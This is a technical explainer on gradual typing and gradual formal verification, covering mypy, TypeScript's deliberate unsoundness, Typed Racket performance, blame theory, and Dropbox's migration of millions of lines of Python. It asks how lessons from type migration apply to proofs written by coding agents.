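# What the Adoption of Gradual Typing Reveals About Phasing Verification into AI-Built Systems

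## Gradual typing and phased verification explained

Gradual typing is a language design in which annotated, type-checked code and unannotated code run together in one program. It lets programmers add machine-checked guarantees to existing software piece by piece, and since the early 2010s companies have converted large Python, JavaScript and PHP codebases this way. Formal verification gives a much stronger guarantee, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do, on every input the statement covers. Few teams outside research have used it, because the proofs took so much skilled labour. AI systems now write both code and proofs, but it is unclear whether teams could phase in proofs as they once phased in types, and whether the lessons of that earlier change hold when the programmer is a coding agent, an AI system that edits code, runs tools and reacts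 to their output in a loop.

### One function in three versions

A type describes a set of values that support the same operations. Python can add two integers, for instance, and can take the length of a list. A type error is an operation applied to the wrong type of value, such as taking the length of an integer. Under dynamic checking, the language looks for type errors while the program runs, immediately before each operation. Under static checking, a separate program called a type checker looks for them before the program runs, by testing whether the code uses values consistently with their declared types. In *What is Gradual Typing*, Jeremy Siek, who developed gradual typing with Walid Taha, writes that static checking catches bugs before they reach users, while dynamic checking lets a programmer run a program without first reshaping it to satisfy a checker.

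The following Python function finds the largest item in a list and returns its position, counting from zero.

```python
def find_max(items):
    """Return the position of the largest item."""
    best = 0
    index = 1
    while index < len(items):
        candidate = items[index]
        if candidate > items[best]:
            best = index
        index = index + 1
    return best
```

The line in triple quotation marks is a note for human readers, and no tool checks it. If a line elsewhere calls `find_max(1234)`, passing a number where the function needs a list, Python enters the function and halts with a type error when it tries to take the length of 1234. Mypy, the static checker that inspired Python's official type syntax, gives no earlier warning because by default it skips any function without annotations. On an old codebase it therefore reports few errors or none. Mypy's *Getting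 started* describes this as a feature, since a team can install the checker first and annotate later.

An annotation declares the type of a value. Annotating `find_max` changes only its first line:

```python
def find_max(items: list[int]) -> int:
```

Now mypy rejects `find_max(1234)` without running anything. It also rejects `find_max([3, 1]).upper()`, where the caller treats the returned number as text, and it checks the function body, so a stray `return "none"` would fail. It rejects `find_max(["pear", "fig"])` too, because the annotation is narrower than the code. That call would have run correctly, since Python can put text in alphabetical order. More fundamentally, no program can predict in general which other programs will hit a type error, so a checker has to reject any that might, including some harmless ones. In Siek's example, the Java compiler rejects a bad call inside a branch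 that never runs.

The third version has annotations that commit to nothing:

```python
def find_max(items: Any) -> Any:
```

Python's `Any` type switches off checking for a value. TypeScript writes it `any`, and theory papers write `?`. *PEP 484* (van Rossum, Lehtosalo and Langa, 2014), the proposal that gave Python its type syntax, defines `Any` so that the checker allows every operation on such a value and lets it be used where any other type is expected. It contrasts `Any` with `object`, which also accepts every value but on which the checker rejects almost every operation. With `Any`, mypy accepts `find_max(1234)` again, and the program fails at run time, as the untyped version did. But mypy now checks the function body, so it would catch a type error involving `index`, whose type it infers from `index = 1`.

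Annotations can also be partly filled in. `list[Any]` rules out 1234 but allows a list of anything. Partly known types like this are the main idea of *Gradual Typing for Functional Languages* (Siek and Taha, 2006). Siek and Taha's type checker compares only the known parts, and they proved that it catches every type error in a fully annotated program before the program runs.

An escape hatch is a permitted way to make a checker accept code it has not checked. `Any` is one, and a cast is another. Writing `cast(list[int], x)` makes the checker treat `x` as a list of integers. Van Rossum and colleagues specify that the checker should "blindly believe the programmer" here, and at run time the cast returns `x` without testing it. A `# type: ignore` comment suppresses the errors on its own line or, at the top of a file, in the whole file.

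### Boundaries and coverage

A boundary is a place where checked code exchanges values with unchecked code. If an unannotated function, which mypy skips, passes the word "banana" to the `list[int]` version of `find_max`, mypy reports nothing. Python does not enforce annotations at run time either, so `find_max` compares the letters and returns 2, the position of the first n, without raising an error.

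TypeScript goes further and removes the annotations before the program runs, which is known as erasure. Python keeps them but ignores them, which has the same effect. Neither language therefore guarantees that the types the checker accepted will hold when the program runs, a property called soundness. Siek and Taha's design does guarantee this, by inserting a run-time check wherever a value passes from an unknown type to a known one, so "banana" would cause an error at the boundary.

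Almost every program uses some library that nobody has annotated. A declaration file, called a stub in Python, gives the types for a library whose own code the checker does not check. The stub for `find_max` would be its annotated first line followed by three dots. Under van Rossum and colleagues' rules, a checker that finds a stub should not read the real module, so if the stub is wrong, the checker can give wrong results without warning. A declaration can also be nearly useless. TypeScript's *Type Declarations* shows how to write an empty one that gives a whole module the type `any`, and according to Python's *Writing and Maintaining Stub Files*, the stubs that mypy's generator produces consist mostly of `Any`.

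Coverage is the share of a codebase's lines, functions or modules that the checker checks. Counting annotations can overstate it badly. For example, the `Any` version of `find_max` is fully annotated but gets almost no checking. Baselines and ratchets help a team raise coverage over time. A baseline is a stored list of existing errors that the checker ignores, so that only new errors block a change. A ratchet is a rule that a measure, such as coverage or the number of suppression comments, must not get worse.

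Siek and Taha's paper appeared in 2006. Microsoft released TypeScript, a typed extension of JavaScript, in 2012, and Facebook introduced Hack, a gradually typed dialect of PHP, in March 2014. Van Rossum and colleagues drafted PEP 484 that September, which took effect with Python 3.5 in 2015. They wrote that they had no desire to make type annotations mandatory, "even by convention".

### Formal verification of the same function

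None of the three versions handles an empty list. `find_max([])` returns 0 even though the list has no item at that position, and the type checker accepts the call because an empty list is still a list of integers. The type checker would also miss the error if a programmer typed `<` instead of `>`, which would make the function return the position of the smallest item. Catching these mistakes takes a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must do.

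Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Dafny's beginner's guide sets this same function as an exercise. One solution reads:

```dafny
method FindMax(a: array<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= best < a.Length
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[best]
{
  best := 0;
  var index := 1;
  while index < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= best < index <= a.Length
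    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < index ==> a[k] <= a[best]
  {
    if a[index] > a[best] { best := index; }
    index := index + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must hold before the call. Here, the array must have at least one element. The caller has to establish this, and the method body may rely on it. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the body has to establish and the caller may rely on. The first guarantees that the result is a valid position, and the second that no element `k` is larger than the one at that position.

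Dafny cannot work out in advance how many times the loop will run, so the programmer helps the proof by supplying the two `invariant` lines, which state conditions that hold on every pass. Dafny proves that each condition holds on entry, and that if it holds before a pass, it also holds after that pass. The second invariant means that `best` marks the largest element examined so far. When the loop ends, `index` equals the length of the array, so every element has been examined and the postcondition follows.

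Dafny searches for a proof automatically. If the search fails, either the code is wrong or the tool missed a proof that exists, and it can be hard to tell which. In systems such as Lean, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a proof checker tests every step. For calls from checked code, the versions compare as follows.

| Mistake | No annotations | `list[int]` | `Any` | Proved in Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
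| Passing 1234 | Crash at run time | Rejected before the run | Crash at run time | Rejected before the run |
| Passing an empty list | Returns 0 | Returns 0 | Returns 0 | Rejected before the run |
| `<` typed for `>` | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Rejected before the run |

Proof tools also have escape hatches that let code rely on unproved assumptions, such as `assume` in Dafny and `sorry` and `axiom` in Lean. Dafny accepts the faulty `FindMax`, which has `<` in place of `>`, if the second invariant is deleted and an `assume` after the loop states that no element exceeds `a[best]`. It emits a warning, which Dafny's reference manual shows how to switch off with the marker `{:axiom}`. A caller that passes 3 and 1 can then prove that it received position 0, although the running program returns 1. Replacing `assume` with `expect` keeps the assumption but tests it at run time,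 so the program halts instead of continuing with the wrong answer.

Verified code also has boundaries with unverified code. Kanig, Chapman and colleagues, who worked on an industrial project verified with the SPARK tools, observe that engineers almost never verify a whole codebase. In Verus, a verifier for Rust, a programmer can attach a specification to an outside function, and the tool accepts it without proof, much as a type checker accepts a declaration file. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* warns that a wrong specification undermines the tool's guarantees. According to Verus' *Calling verified code from unverified code*, nothing checks the preconditions when unverified code makes the call. Unverified code could pass `FindMax` an empty array, and the proof would not cover the result.

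Even a complete proof covers only what the specification contains. Without its second `ensures` line, `FindMax` would pass verification with a body that always returns 0. Dafny's guide shows the same problem with an absolute-value method whose specification requires only a non-negative result, so always returning 0 satisfies it.

The proofs are also long. *Gradual C0* (DiVincenzo, McCormack and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a function that adds an item to the end of a linked list. A conventional verifier needs 27 lines of auxiliary proof material for 18 lines of program and wanted specification. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann, a computer scientist, expects AI to remove most of that work, because a proof checker rejects any bad proof a model writes.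 The hard part would then be writing the specification.

### The mapping, and how to test it

The comparison between the two kinds of checking pairs their parts like this:

| Gradual typing | Formal verification | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Specification | `list[int]`; the `requires` and `ensures` lines |
| Any type | Unproved assumption | `items: Any`; `assume` |
| Untyped module | Unverified module | The caller that passes "banana"; the caller that passes an empty array |
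| Type checker | Proof checker | mypy; Dafny's verifier |

Researchers have already built on this resemblance. In gradual verification, which is inspired by gradual typing, a specification may contain `?` for any part not yet written. The verifier proves what it can and inserts run-time checks wherever it had to rely on the unknown part. DiVincenzo and colleagues implemented this for C0, a safe subset of C made for teaching, and tested partial specifications of four data structures. Run-time overhead was on average 11 to 34 percent lower than when everything was checked at run time. So the idea carries over from typing to verification as a language design, at least for small programs with specifications prepared by experts. The C0 work doesn't show whether a team with a large codebase would get from no proofs to many in this way.

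The example itself gives reasons to doubt the comparison. Annotating `find_max` took one line, while proving it took a precondition, two postconditions and two invariants. The `Any` type and the unproved assumption are also less alike than the table makes them look. `Any` stops the checker from drawing conclusions about a value, whereas `assume` gives it a conclusion, possibly a false one, that other proofs can then build on. In that respect, a cast is more like `assume`. Programmers who adopted types found annotating tedious, so their experience may be no guide to an agent that can write invariants without tiring and can just as easily write `assume`.

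The evidence on these questions varies widely in kind. Theorems hold for every program in an idealised language, but real languages are messier. Company accounts describe large codebases, but the people who ran the migrations usually wrote them, and the accounts can't show what would have happened without the migration. Repository studies cover many projects, but it is hard to separate cause from correlation in them. Experiments can show cause, though mostly on small tasks, and surveys collect opinions. Measurements of coding agents address the question most directly, but they go out of date with each new model. Proof benchmarks score what a machine can grade, which seldom includes whether a specification captures what people wanted. Field reports show that it was possible to prove properties of real software, but experts often chose the target, and projects that gave up tend not to publish.

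## Theory: what can be promised when only part of a program is checked

In a sound language, a fully annotated program that passes the type checker has no type errors. A partly migrated codebase gets a weaker guarantee, and how much weaker depends on what the checker compares before the program runs and what the language does at run time where typed and untyped code meet.

### Consistency

A type checker tests a call by comparing the argument's type with the parameter's type. In the simplest languages the two must be equal, but equality is no use for `?`, since nobody can say yet whether `?` equals `int`. Siek and Taha replaced equality with a looser relation called consistency, written `~`. It has four rules:

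```
T ~ T
T ~ ?
? ~ T
S1 → S2  ~  T1 → T2     if S1 ~ T1 and S2 ~ T2
```

Here `S1 → S2` is the type of a function that takes an S1 and returns an S2. By the last rule, `? → int` is consistent with `int → int`, so a programmer can pass a function whose parameter is unannotated to code that expects a function from integers to integers. `bool → int` is not consistent with `int → int`, because `bool` and `int` are not consistent. In other words, two types are consistent if each `?` can be filled in so that the types become equal.

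Consistency is not transitive. `int ~ ?` and `? ~ str` both hold, but `int ~ str` does not, because `?` stands for `int` in the first pair and `str` in the second. If consistency were transitive, any two types would be consistent by way of `?`, and the checker would accept every program.

The price is that a value can reach the wrong place by a detour:

```python
def double(n: int) -> int:
    return n * 2

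def relay(x):
    return double(x)

double("ab")   # rejected: str is not consistent with int
relay("ab")    # accepted: str ~ ?, and then ? ~ int
```

Each step of the detour is consistent, so a gradual type checker accepts the last line.

Siek and Taha first tried to build on Satish Thatte's quasi-static typing, which treats the unknown type as a supertype of every other type. The checker can therefore treat any value as unknown, and it can also convert an unknown value to a specific type. Together, these rules let it convert `true` to unknown and then to a number, so it accepts a call that passes `true` to a function declared on numbers, even in a fully annotated program. Thatte added a second pass to find conversions that could never succeed, but Siek and Taha showed that it misses this error. Their own checker avoids the problem by using consistency. If a program contains no `?`, the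 rules that mention `?` never apply and consistency reduces to equality, so the checker catches every type error in a fully annotated program.

### Casts and blame

Accepting `relay("ab")` postpones a test, and a sound language has to carry it out later. Siek and Taha's compiler inserts a cast wherever the checker relied on consistency between two different types. Unlike Python's `cast`, which returns the value unexamined, these casts test it at run time. In the notation of Siek, Vitousek and colleagues (2015), in *Refined Criteria for Gradual Typing*, `v : S ⇒ T` casts the value `v` from type S to type T, and each cast has a label recording its place in the source code. With casts inserted, the call to `relay` and the body of `relay` look like this:

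```
relay("ab" : str ⇒¹ ?)          the call
double(x : ? ⇒² int)            inside relay
```

The program then runs in two steps:

```
double("ab" : str ⇒¹ ? ⇒² int)      relay's argument replaces x
blame 2                             str and int differ
```

Cast 1 tags the string as a `str` without changing it. Cast 2 requires an `int`, so the run-time system compares the tag with `int`. Because they differ, the program halts before any of `double` runs and reports label 2, which identifies the call inside `relay`. Ordinary Python would have returned "abab". If the value had been 21, the tag would have matched, both casts would have disappeared, and `double` would have returned 42.

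The label marks the place where an unchecked value entered checked code, not the line with the programmer's mistake, `relay("ab")`. Both lines are unannotated, so the label at least points to the right side of the boundary.

Functions are harder, because no procedure can decide in general whether an unannotated function always returns a number. The run-time system therefore lets the function through inside a wrapper that casts each argument and each result. The following program, adapted from an example by Siek and colleagues, estimates the slope of a curve:

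```python
def slope(curve: Callable[[float], float], at: float) -> float:
    step = 0.01
    return (curve(at + step) - curve(at)) / step

def root(n):
    if n >= 0:
        return n ** 0.5

slope(root, -3.0)
```

For negative inputs, `root` returns Python's empty value, `None`. The cast on that result fails inside `slope`, whose code is correct and fully annotated, so an ordinary error message would point to the wrong function. But the cast is labeled with the last line, where the program passed `root` to `slope`, so the error report names that line. Robert Findler and Matthias Felleisen developed this technique in 2002 for contracts, which are run-time checks on what a function receives and returns.

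*Well-typed programs can't be blamed*, by Wadler and Findler, identifies which side of a boundary can be at fault when a cast fails. A failed cast assigns positive blame if the value inside it broke the agreement, and negative blame if the surrounding code did. Suppose a program passes `double` to unannotated code, which calls it with a string. The call splits the cast around `double` into one cast on the result, which keeps its label, and one on the argument, which gets the opposite label because the caller supplied the argument. The string fails the argument cast, so the caller gets the blame. Wadler and Findler proved that a cast to a less precise type never produces positive blame, and that a cast to a more precise type never produces negative blame. So when a mixed program fails at a boundary, the less precisely typed side is at fault.

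That conclusion takes the annotations as given. If an unannotated caller passed `["pear", "fig"]` to the `list[int]` version of `find_max`, a language with these casts would blame the caller, even though the call worked before the annotation was added.

### The gradual guarantee

Blame helps a team trace a failure, but a team in mid-migration also needs some assurance that annotating a working program will not break it. Siek and colleagues formalized this requirement as the gradual guarantee because some languages that researchers called gradual did not meet it.

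The guarantee compares versions of one program that differ only in their annotations. `e ⊑ e'` means that `e` is at least as precisely annotated as `e'`, where every type is at least as precise as `?`. `e ⇓ v` means that `e` finishes with the result `v`. The theorem for their core language is:

```
Suppose e ⊑ e' and e has type T. Then:

1.  e' has some type T', and T ⊑ T'.

2.  If e ⇓ v, then e' ⇓ v' and v ⊑ v'.
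    If e runs forever, so does e'.

3.  If e' ⇓ v', then e ⇓ v with v ⊑ v', or e ⇓ blame.
    If e' runs forever, then e runs forever or e ⇓ blame.
```

Parts 1 and 2 cover removing annotations. A program that passed the checker still passes, and a program that finished still finishes with the same result, apart from any annotations inside that result. Part 3 covers adding annotations. If the checker accepts the new ones, the program either behaves as before or halts with a cast error.

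Siek and colleagues show this with the program `outer(inner(42))`, in which both functions return their argument unchanged.

| Parameter of `inner` | Parameter of `outer` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| unannotated | unannotated | 42 |
| unannotated | `int` | 42 |
| `int` | unannotated | 42 |
| `int` | `int` | 42 |
| unannotated | `bool` | Cast error during the run |
| `bool` | `bool` | Rejected before the run |

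Adding correct annotations doesn't change a program's result, whatever order the programmer adds them in. An annotation is correct if it agrees with some fully annotated version of the program that passes the checker. Siek and colleagues also wanted automatic tools to be able to add types without making programs misbehave unpredictably. The same concern applies to a coding agent that annotates thousands of functions. Under the guarantee, its wrong annotations can stop a program but can't silently change what it computes. Stopping a program in production is still an outage, so tests are still needed.

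A language design can easily break the guarantee. In TS*, a research language that adds types to JavaScript for security, a framework that calls a client's function works when both are unannotated and when both are annotated. If the programmer annotates only the framework, the program halts, because TS* does not convert the client's unannotated function to `bool → bool`. The programmer then has to change the framework and its clients together, which gradual typing is meant to avoid. Siek and Taha's own 2006 design breaks the guarantee for mutable cells. It treats a cell that holds an `int` and a cell that holds a `?` as inconsistent, so the checker rejects some half-annotated programs whose unannotated and fully annotated versions it accepts.

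Python is a more awkward case. When Michael Vitousek and colleagues added types to third-party libraries in Reticulated Python, a gradually typed research variant of the language, the wrappers that enforce types at boundaries caused problems. A wrapped object is a different object from the original, so a test of whether two variables refer to the same object can be true in the fully annotated program and false once a programmer loosens one annotation.

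Siek and colleagues proved the guarantee for a small functional language and checked the main lemma in the proof assistant Isabelle. They left open whether a full language with modern features could satisfy it.

### Full checks, shallow checks and erasure

A language can meet the run-time half of the gradual guarantee without enforcing any types. If it erases annotations, the annotated and unannotated versions run as the same program. The guarantee therefore also needs an account of what types mean at run time, and languages differ widely on that.

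*A Spectrum of Type Soundness and Performance* (Greenman and Felleisen, 2018) uses one mathematical model to compare three ways of handling values that cross the boundary between typed and untyped code. Under full checks, the language tests a number directly, tests a pair component by component, and wraps a function to monitor its later calls. Under shallow checks, it first tests only the outermost layer, such as whether the value is a pair, and tests the parts when typed code takes them out. Under erasure, it tests nothing.

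The typed `find_max`, which expects a `list[int]`, separates the three when unannotated code calls it with text:

| Argument | Full checks | Shallow checks | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"banana"` | Error at the call | Error at the call | Returns 2 |
| `["pear", "fig"]` | Error at the call | Error when the loop reads "fig" | Returns 0 |
| `["pear"]` | Error at the call | Returns 0 | Returns 0 |

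With shallow checks, the function accepts `["pear"]` because the argument is a list and the loop never reads an item from it. Full checks require more than the table shows, because other code can change a Python list after the call. The language would also have to wrap the list and monitor later reads and writes.

Each treatment has its own soundness theorem. With full checks, an expression of type `int` produces an integer, halts with an error, or runs forever, and an operation can receive a value of the wrong kind only in untyped code. With shallow checks, an expression typed as a pair of integers produces a pair, but the pair can contain anything. With erasure, the theorem guarantees only that an expression produces some value, halts with an error, or runs forever, regardless of its type. An expression of type `Int` can therefore evaluate to a pair, as an example from Greenman and Felleisen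 shows.

When an erased program runs, the underlying language still halts on operations it can't perform, such as calling a number as if it were a function. But this only catches errors that involve distinctions the language itself makes. Greenman and Felleisen's model has a type for natural numbers, but arithmetic works just as well on −3, so under erasure a negative number of that type may cause no error. Nearly all specifications make distinctions that the underlying language doesn't. An ordinary language doesn't halt when `best` fails to mark the largest element, so erasing a specification at a boundary loses more than erasing `list[int]` does.

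Gierczak, Menon and colleagues observe in *Gradually Typed Languages Should Be Vigilant!* (2024) that industry has mostly chosen erasure, while academic researchers have mostly chosen enforcement. Instagram's Static Python is an exception, a sound type system for a subset of Python whose type-based optimisations save more time than the checks add, according to *Gradual Soundness* (2022).

### Why TypeScript is unsound on purpose

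TypeScript's designers deliberately gave up soundness. Bierman, Abadi and Torgersen explain in *Understanding TypeScript* that people use the language to add types to existing JavaScript libraries as well as to write new code, so it has to allow common JavaScript patterns even where no sound rule would permit them. The usual remedy, casts that test values at run time, is impractical because TypeScript erases its types before the program runs. The TypeScript team's design goals include fully erasable types, no run-time overhead, and JavaScript output that a reader would recognise. The team lists a sound type system as a non-goal, preferring to "strike a balance between correctness and productivity".

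Some of the holes are places where the programmer overrides the checker. TypeScript's *Soundness* gives the example `("23" as any) as number`, which the checker accepts as a number although the value is still a string. The programmer has written out the same detour through `any` that consistency allows, and nothing checks the value at the end.

Other holes come from particular habits of JavaScript programmers. A function that registers a handler for any input event will accept a handler that works only for keyboard events. If a mouse event arrives, the handler looks for a key code that isn't there. A strict rule would reject this code, but it would also reject much event handling that works in practice. TypeScript later added an option, `strictFunctionTypes`, that reports this case as an error. The TypeScript handbook page *Type Compatibility* defends the remaining unsound places as deliberate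 choices.

Bierman and colleagues acknowledge that this defence has limits. They write that the type system is usually, but not always, right about the values a program handles. That makes it more than adequate for finding bugs and powering editor features such as completion, but possibly inadequate where a program needs precise guarantees, for example for security. People write proofs to get precise guarantees, so TypeScript's success with unsound types is weak support for letting unverified code call verified code unchecked.

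Types can also be enforced in JavaScript. In *Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript* (2014), Rastogi, Swamy and colleagues built a compiler mode that still emitted plain JavaScript but applied stricter static rules and added run-time checks for whatever those rules left undecided. Compiling their own 90,000-line compiler this way exposed programming errors and made the compiler about 15 percent slower. That code already had type annotations, however, and they reported that run-time checks can slow unannotated code much more.

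### What full checks cost

The strongest argument against enforcement has been that it slows programs down. Before 2016, most papers on sound gradual typing gave no systematic measurements, and some reported slowdowns of up to a hundredfold in programs that mixed typed and untyped code. *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* (Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues, 2016) measured the slowdown systematically for Typed Racket, the typed sister language of Racket and one of the most mature sound systems. Typed Racket programmers annotate a whole module at a time, and the language uses contracts to enforce types between typed and untyped modules.

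They tried every possible stage of a migration. A program with *n* modules has 2ⁿ configurations, since each module is either typed or untyped. They fully annotated twelve programs of 2 to 16 modules each and generated every configuration, 75,844 in total. A 10-module music synthesiser has 1,024 configurations and a 16-module typesetting program has 65,536.

*Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* then classified each configuration by its running time relative to the original untyped program. A team picks a slowdown N that it would accept in a released product and a larger one, M, that it could tolerate during development. Configurations slower than M are unacceptable, and the method also counts how many more modules the team would have to annotate to reach an acceptable one. The paper's thresholds were generous, since a threefold slowdown still counted as releasable and a tenfold one as usable in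 development.

*Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* (2016) found that the vast majority of mixtures of typed and untyped code ran more than three times slower than the untyped program, and some ran more than a hundred times slower. It called the slowdown from enforcing soundness in Typed Racket "not tolerable" and concluded that sound gradual typing would be dead if other implementations did as badly.

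The worst configurations were often slower than both the fully untyped and the fully typed versions of the same program. This is a serious problem for gradual adoption because the slowdown peaks somewhere in the middle, where a real migration spends its time, before the benefits arrive. Programmers also had no good way to predict which module would cause the slowdown. It depends on how often values cross a boundary, and a module boundary that looks unimportant in the source may sit inside the program's busiest loop.

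Later work removed much of this overhead. A 2017 reply, *Sound gradual typing only mostly dead*, ran the same kind of benchmarks on Pycket, an experimental Racket compiler that optimises code while it runs. Pycket removed more than 90 percent of the overhead on typical benchmarks. *Corpse Reviver* (2020) presents a tool that analyses the untyped modules before the program runs and tries to prove that their values will satisfy the types at each boundary, so that the compiler can drop the check. On a dozen programs with a median overhead of 2.5 times and a worst case of 80.6 times, it removed the overhead in most cases, and the worst that remained was 1.5 times. *Compiling Gradual Types with Evidence* (2025) describes a new compiler for sound gradual types whose performance varies less between different mixtures of typed and untyped code.

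*Corpse Reviver* matters for proofs because it uses verification to replace a run-time check that a boundary seemed to need permanently. The tool analyzed the untyped modules enough to show that they already met the boundary's requirements, without anyone having to annotate them.

Shallow checks affect running time differently. *Optimizing and Evaluating Transient Gradual Typing* (2019) reports measurements of ten benchmarks in Reticulated Python, taken on randomly sampled mixtures of typed and untyped code because there were too many to run them all. Running time grew roughly in line with the number of annotations, and the fully typed program was the slowest, since each annotation adds checks. A team using shallow checks therefore avoids the severe slowdowns that full checks can cause in partly typed programs, but its program gets a little slower with each function it annotates. With full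 checks, the program may slow down sharply before it gets faster. Erasure adds no running time at any stage, which was a strong argument for it at a company with a large codebase and no special compiler.

### Gradual verification

Wadler and Findler's system also allows casts to types with conditions attached, such as the integers that are at least 0. Such a cast tests the condition. Their theorem about blame covers these casts too, so when a check fails, the side with the weaker condition is at fault. Lehmann and Tanter (2017) extended this to conditions that are only partly known. A checker can then reject some uses of a value, accept others outright, and accept the rest subject to a run-time check.

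In 2018 Johannes Bader, Jonathan Aldrich and Éric Tanter applied this to preconditions and postconditions in the original design for gradual verification. A programmer may write a complete formula, a partial formula such as `φ && ?`, or just `?`. The partial formula stands for any formula that implies φ and does not contradict itself. The verifier accepts a step if some choice for the unknown part would make it valid. This is the consistency test with implication in place of equality.

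Take `FindMax` with a postcondition that covers only the range of the result. The notation borrows Dafny's syntax, though Dafny itself has no `?`.

```
method FindMax(a: array<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= best < a.Length && ?
```

What happens to a caller depends on what it needs to be true after the call:

| Needed by the caller | Relation to the postcondition | Result |
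|---|---|---|
| `best < a.Length` | Follows from the known part | Proved, with no run-time check |
| `a[0] <= a[best]` | `?` could stand for it | Accepted, with a run-time check |
| `best == a.Length` | Contradicts the known part | Rejected |

An ordinary verifier would also reject the middle row, because it can use only what the postcondition states. A programmer would then have to finish the specification of `FindMax` and its supporting loop invariants before verifying any caller that depended on it.

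The unknown part can also go inside the method. If a programmer writes `?` for the loop invariants, the verifier has too little information after the loop to prove that `best` is in range, so it inserts a check of the postcondition when the method returns. This lets a team postpone writing the loop invariants, the part of the proof that takes the most work. The check has to be something a program can compute. A program can compare `a[best]` with every element, though the loop is slow. No run-time check can establish that a method always finishes, so the team must either prove a property like that or leave it out.

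Bader and colleagues proved a counterpart of the gradual guarantee. If a program verifies and runs, replacing part of its specification with `?` never makes the verifier reject it or adds a run-time failure. A team can therefore write specifications in any order and, if one turns out too hard to prove, loosen it without rewriting the rest.

Their design did not handle programs that build and modify data structures in memory. Proofs about such programs must also show which memory each function may touch. Gradual C0, built by DiVincenzo and colleagues, handles these programs by extending Viper, an existing verification tool. Viper runs through a program with symbols in place of actual values and collects the facts that must hold. Where a specification leaves memory access unknown, the compiled program tracks memory permissions while it runs, which adds overhead.

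DiVincenzo and colleagues measured an average run-time overhead 11 to 34 percent lower than with everything checked at run time. Because that baseline already includes all the checks, the figures measure how much static proof saves and give little indication of how much slower the program is than one with no checks. More encouragingly, the team found that the worst configurations, where Typed Racket had done badly, were predictable and that programmers could avoid them. But they tested only four data structures, which is far from a real system with hundreds of modules. They also note that Gradual C0 can't yet express everything that the best static verifiers can.

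The guarantee a team gets in practice also depends on whether the tool implements the design correctly. *Sound Gradual Verification with Symbolic Execution* (2023) proves that the approach behind Gradual C0 is sound, which had been an open question. Work on the proof uncovered a soundness bug in an implemented gradual verifier, and the paper describes a fix.

Most verifiers in use, including Dafny and Verus, in effect apply erasure to calls from unverified code. Programmers can add run-time tests by hand, but they have to know where the tests are needed. In gradual verification, the tool finds those places.

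### When the specification is wrong

Every theorem in this area is relative to the annotations or specifications that someone wrote. Siek and colleagues define a correct annotation only by whether the program passes the checker, not by what the programmer intended. In one of their examples, a function that returns a greatest common divisor and two coefficients is annotated as returning three integers. A version that returned the coefficients in the wrong order would also satisfy the annotation.

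Run-time checks do expose one kind of mistake, a specification that demands too much. Suppose the specification of `FindMax` wrongly requires at least two elements. The first unverified caller to pass a single element fails the check, and the programmer learns that there is a problem, although the caller is wrongly blamed at first. With erasure, the call goes through and the programmer gets no sign of the mistake.

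A precondition that no input satisfies, such as `a.Length < 0`, lets any method body pass verification, because a proof that starts from an impossible assumption can reach any conclusion. Verifying the callers would reveal the mistake, since none of them could establish the precondition. But early in a phased adoption, most callers are unverified. A run-time check at the boundary would fail on the first call. Without one, the method can run for a long time with a proof that guarantees nothing about what it does.

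Checks can't catch an error when the specification demands too little to rule it out, or when the code and the specification share the same mistake. If an agent misreads a request for the largest item as one for the smallest, it may write `<` in the loop and state in the postcondition that no element is smaller than `a[best]`. The proof succeeds, every run-time check passes, and unverified callers receive the wrong position with no error. Catching this mistake requires comparing the specification with the original request, for instance by checking that the postcondition accepts position 0 for the list `[3, 1]` and rejects position 1.

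## Company accounts: type checking in Python at Dropbox and Instagram

Engineers at Dropbox and Instagram have written in some detail about annotating millions of lines of Python while other people were changing the code. The theory of gradual typing describes what a partly annotated program guarantees, but not how to do this work. Both companies began with annotations that had no effect at run time, and Instagram later started to enforce some of them.

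### Four million lines at Dropbox

Mypy grew out of Jukka Lehtosalo's doctoral research at Cambridge, which aimed to make one language suit both short scripts and huge codebases. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, persuaded Lehtosalo to adopt Python's syntax and then to join Dropbox. *Our journey to type checking 4 million lines of Python* (Lehtosalo, 2019) dates the company's first serious trials of mypy to a hack week in 2014. The checker looked promising but was not ready for wide use. In late 2015 Dropbox formed a three-person team, including van Rossum, to work on it.

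By the end of 2016, Dropbox had annotated about 420,000 lines of Python. Sullivan (2019), in *Getting to Three Million Lines of Type-Annotated Python*, reported that engineers had added more than half of the three million in 2018. In a September 2019 post, Lehtosalo put the count for the largest repository at almost four million, after about three years. Dropbox already had over four million lines of Python when the migration began, and engineers kept writing more, so these totals don't show what share of the code mypy still skipped.

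Lehtosalo's main argument for types is that they make a large codebase readable. Someone reading the unannotated `find_max` can't tell whether it accepts a tuple or ever returns `None`. A comment could explain this, but comments go out of date, whereas mypy reports an error when an annotation no longer fits the code. Editors also use annotations to suggest completions, which some programmers found to be the biggest and quickest benefit. An annotation was therefore immediately useful to engineers, even if it never caught a bug. A postcondition can inform readers in the same way, but a loop invariant mostly helps the prover.

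### Making the checker fast enough

Dropbox regularly surveyed its engineers about mypy, and their top requests were more coverage and faster runs. To speed up mypy, the team started with incremental checking. Mypy saves its results for each module and, on the next run, re-checks only the modules that changed and those that depend on them. Often it can skip the dependent modules too. For example, if a programmer rewrites the loop in `find_max` but leaves its first line alone, mypy doesn't need to re-check the modules that call it. To avoid a slow first run, mypy also downloads a recent copy of the saved data from a central store.

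Many runs still took about a minute, because hundreds of modules imported one another in circles and a change to any of them made mypy process the whole circle. The team didn't know that code well enough to untangle it, so they wrote the mypy daemon, a server that keeps information about the whole codebase in memory and records which functions use which. After an edit, it re-checks only the functions the change affects, which cut most runs to a few seconds.

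Running mypy from scratch took over 15 minutes and got slower every week because engineers kept adding annotations for it to check. The team then wrote mypyc, a compiler that uses annotations to turn Python into faster C code. Mypy's code was already fully annotated, so they compiled it with mypyc, which made runs from scratch about four times faster. The daemon and mypyc together made checking 44 times faster at the 75th percentile.

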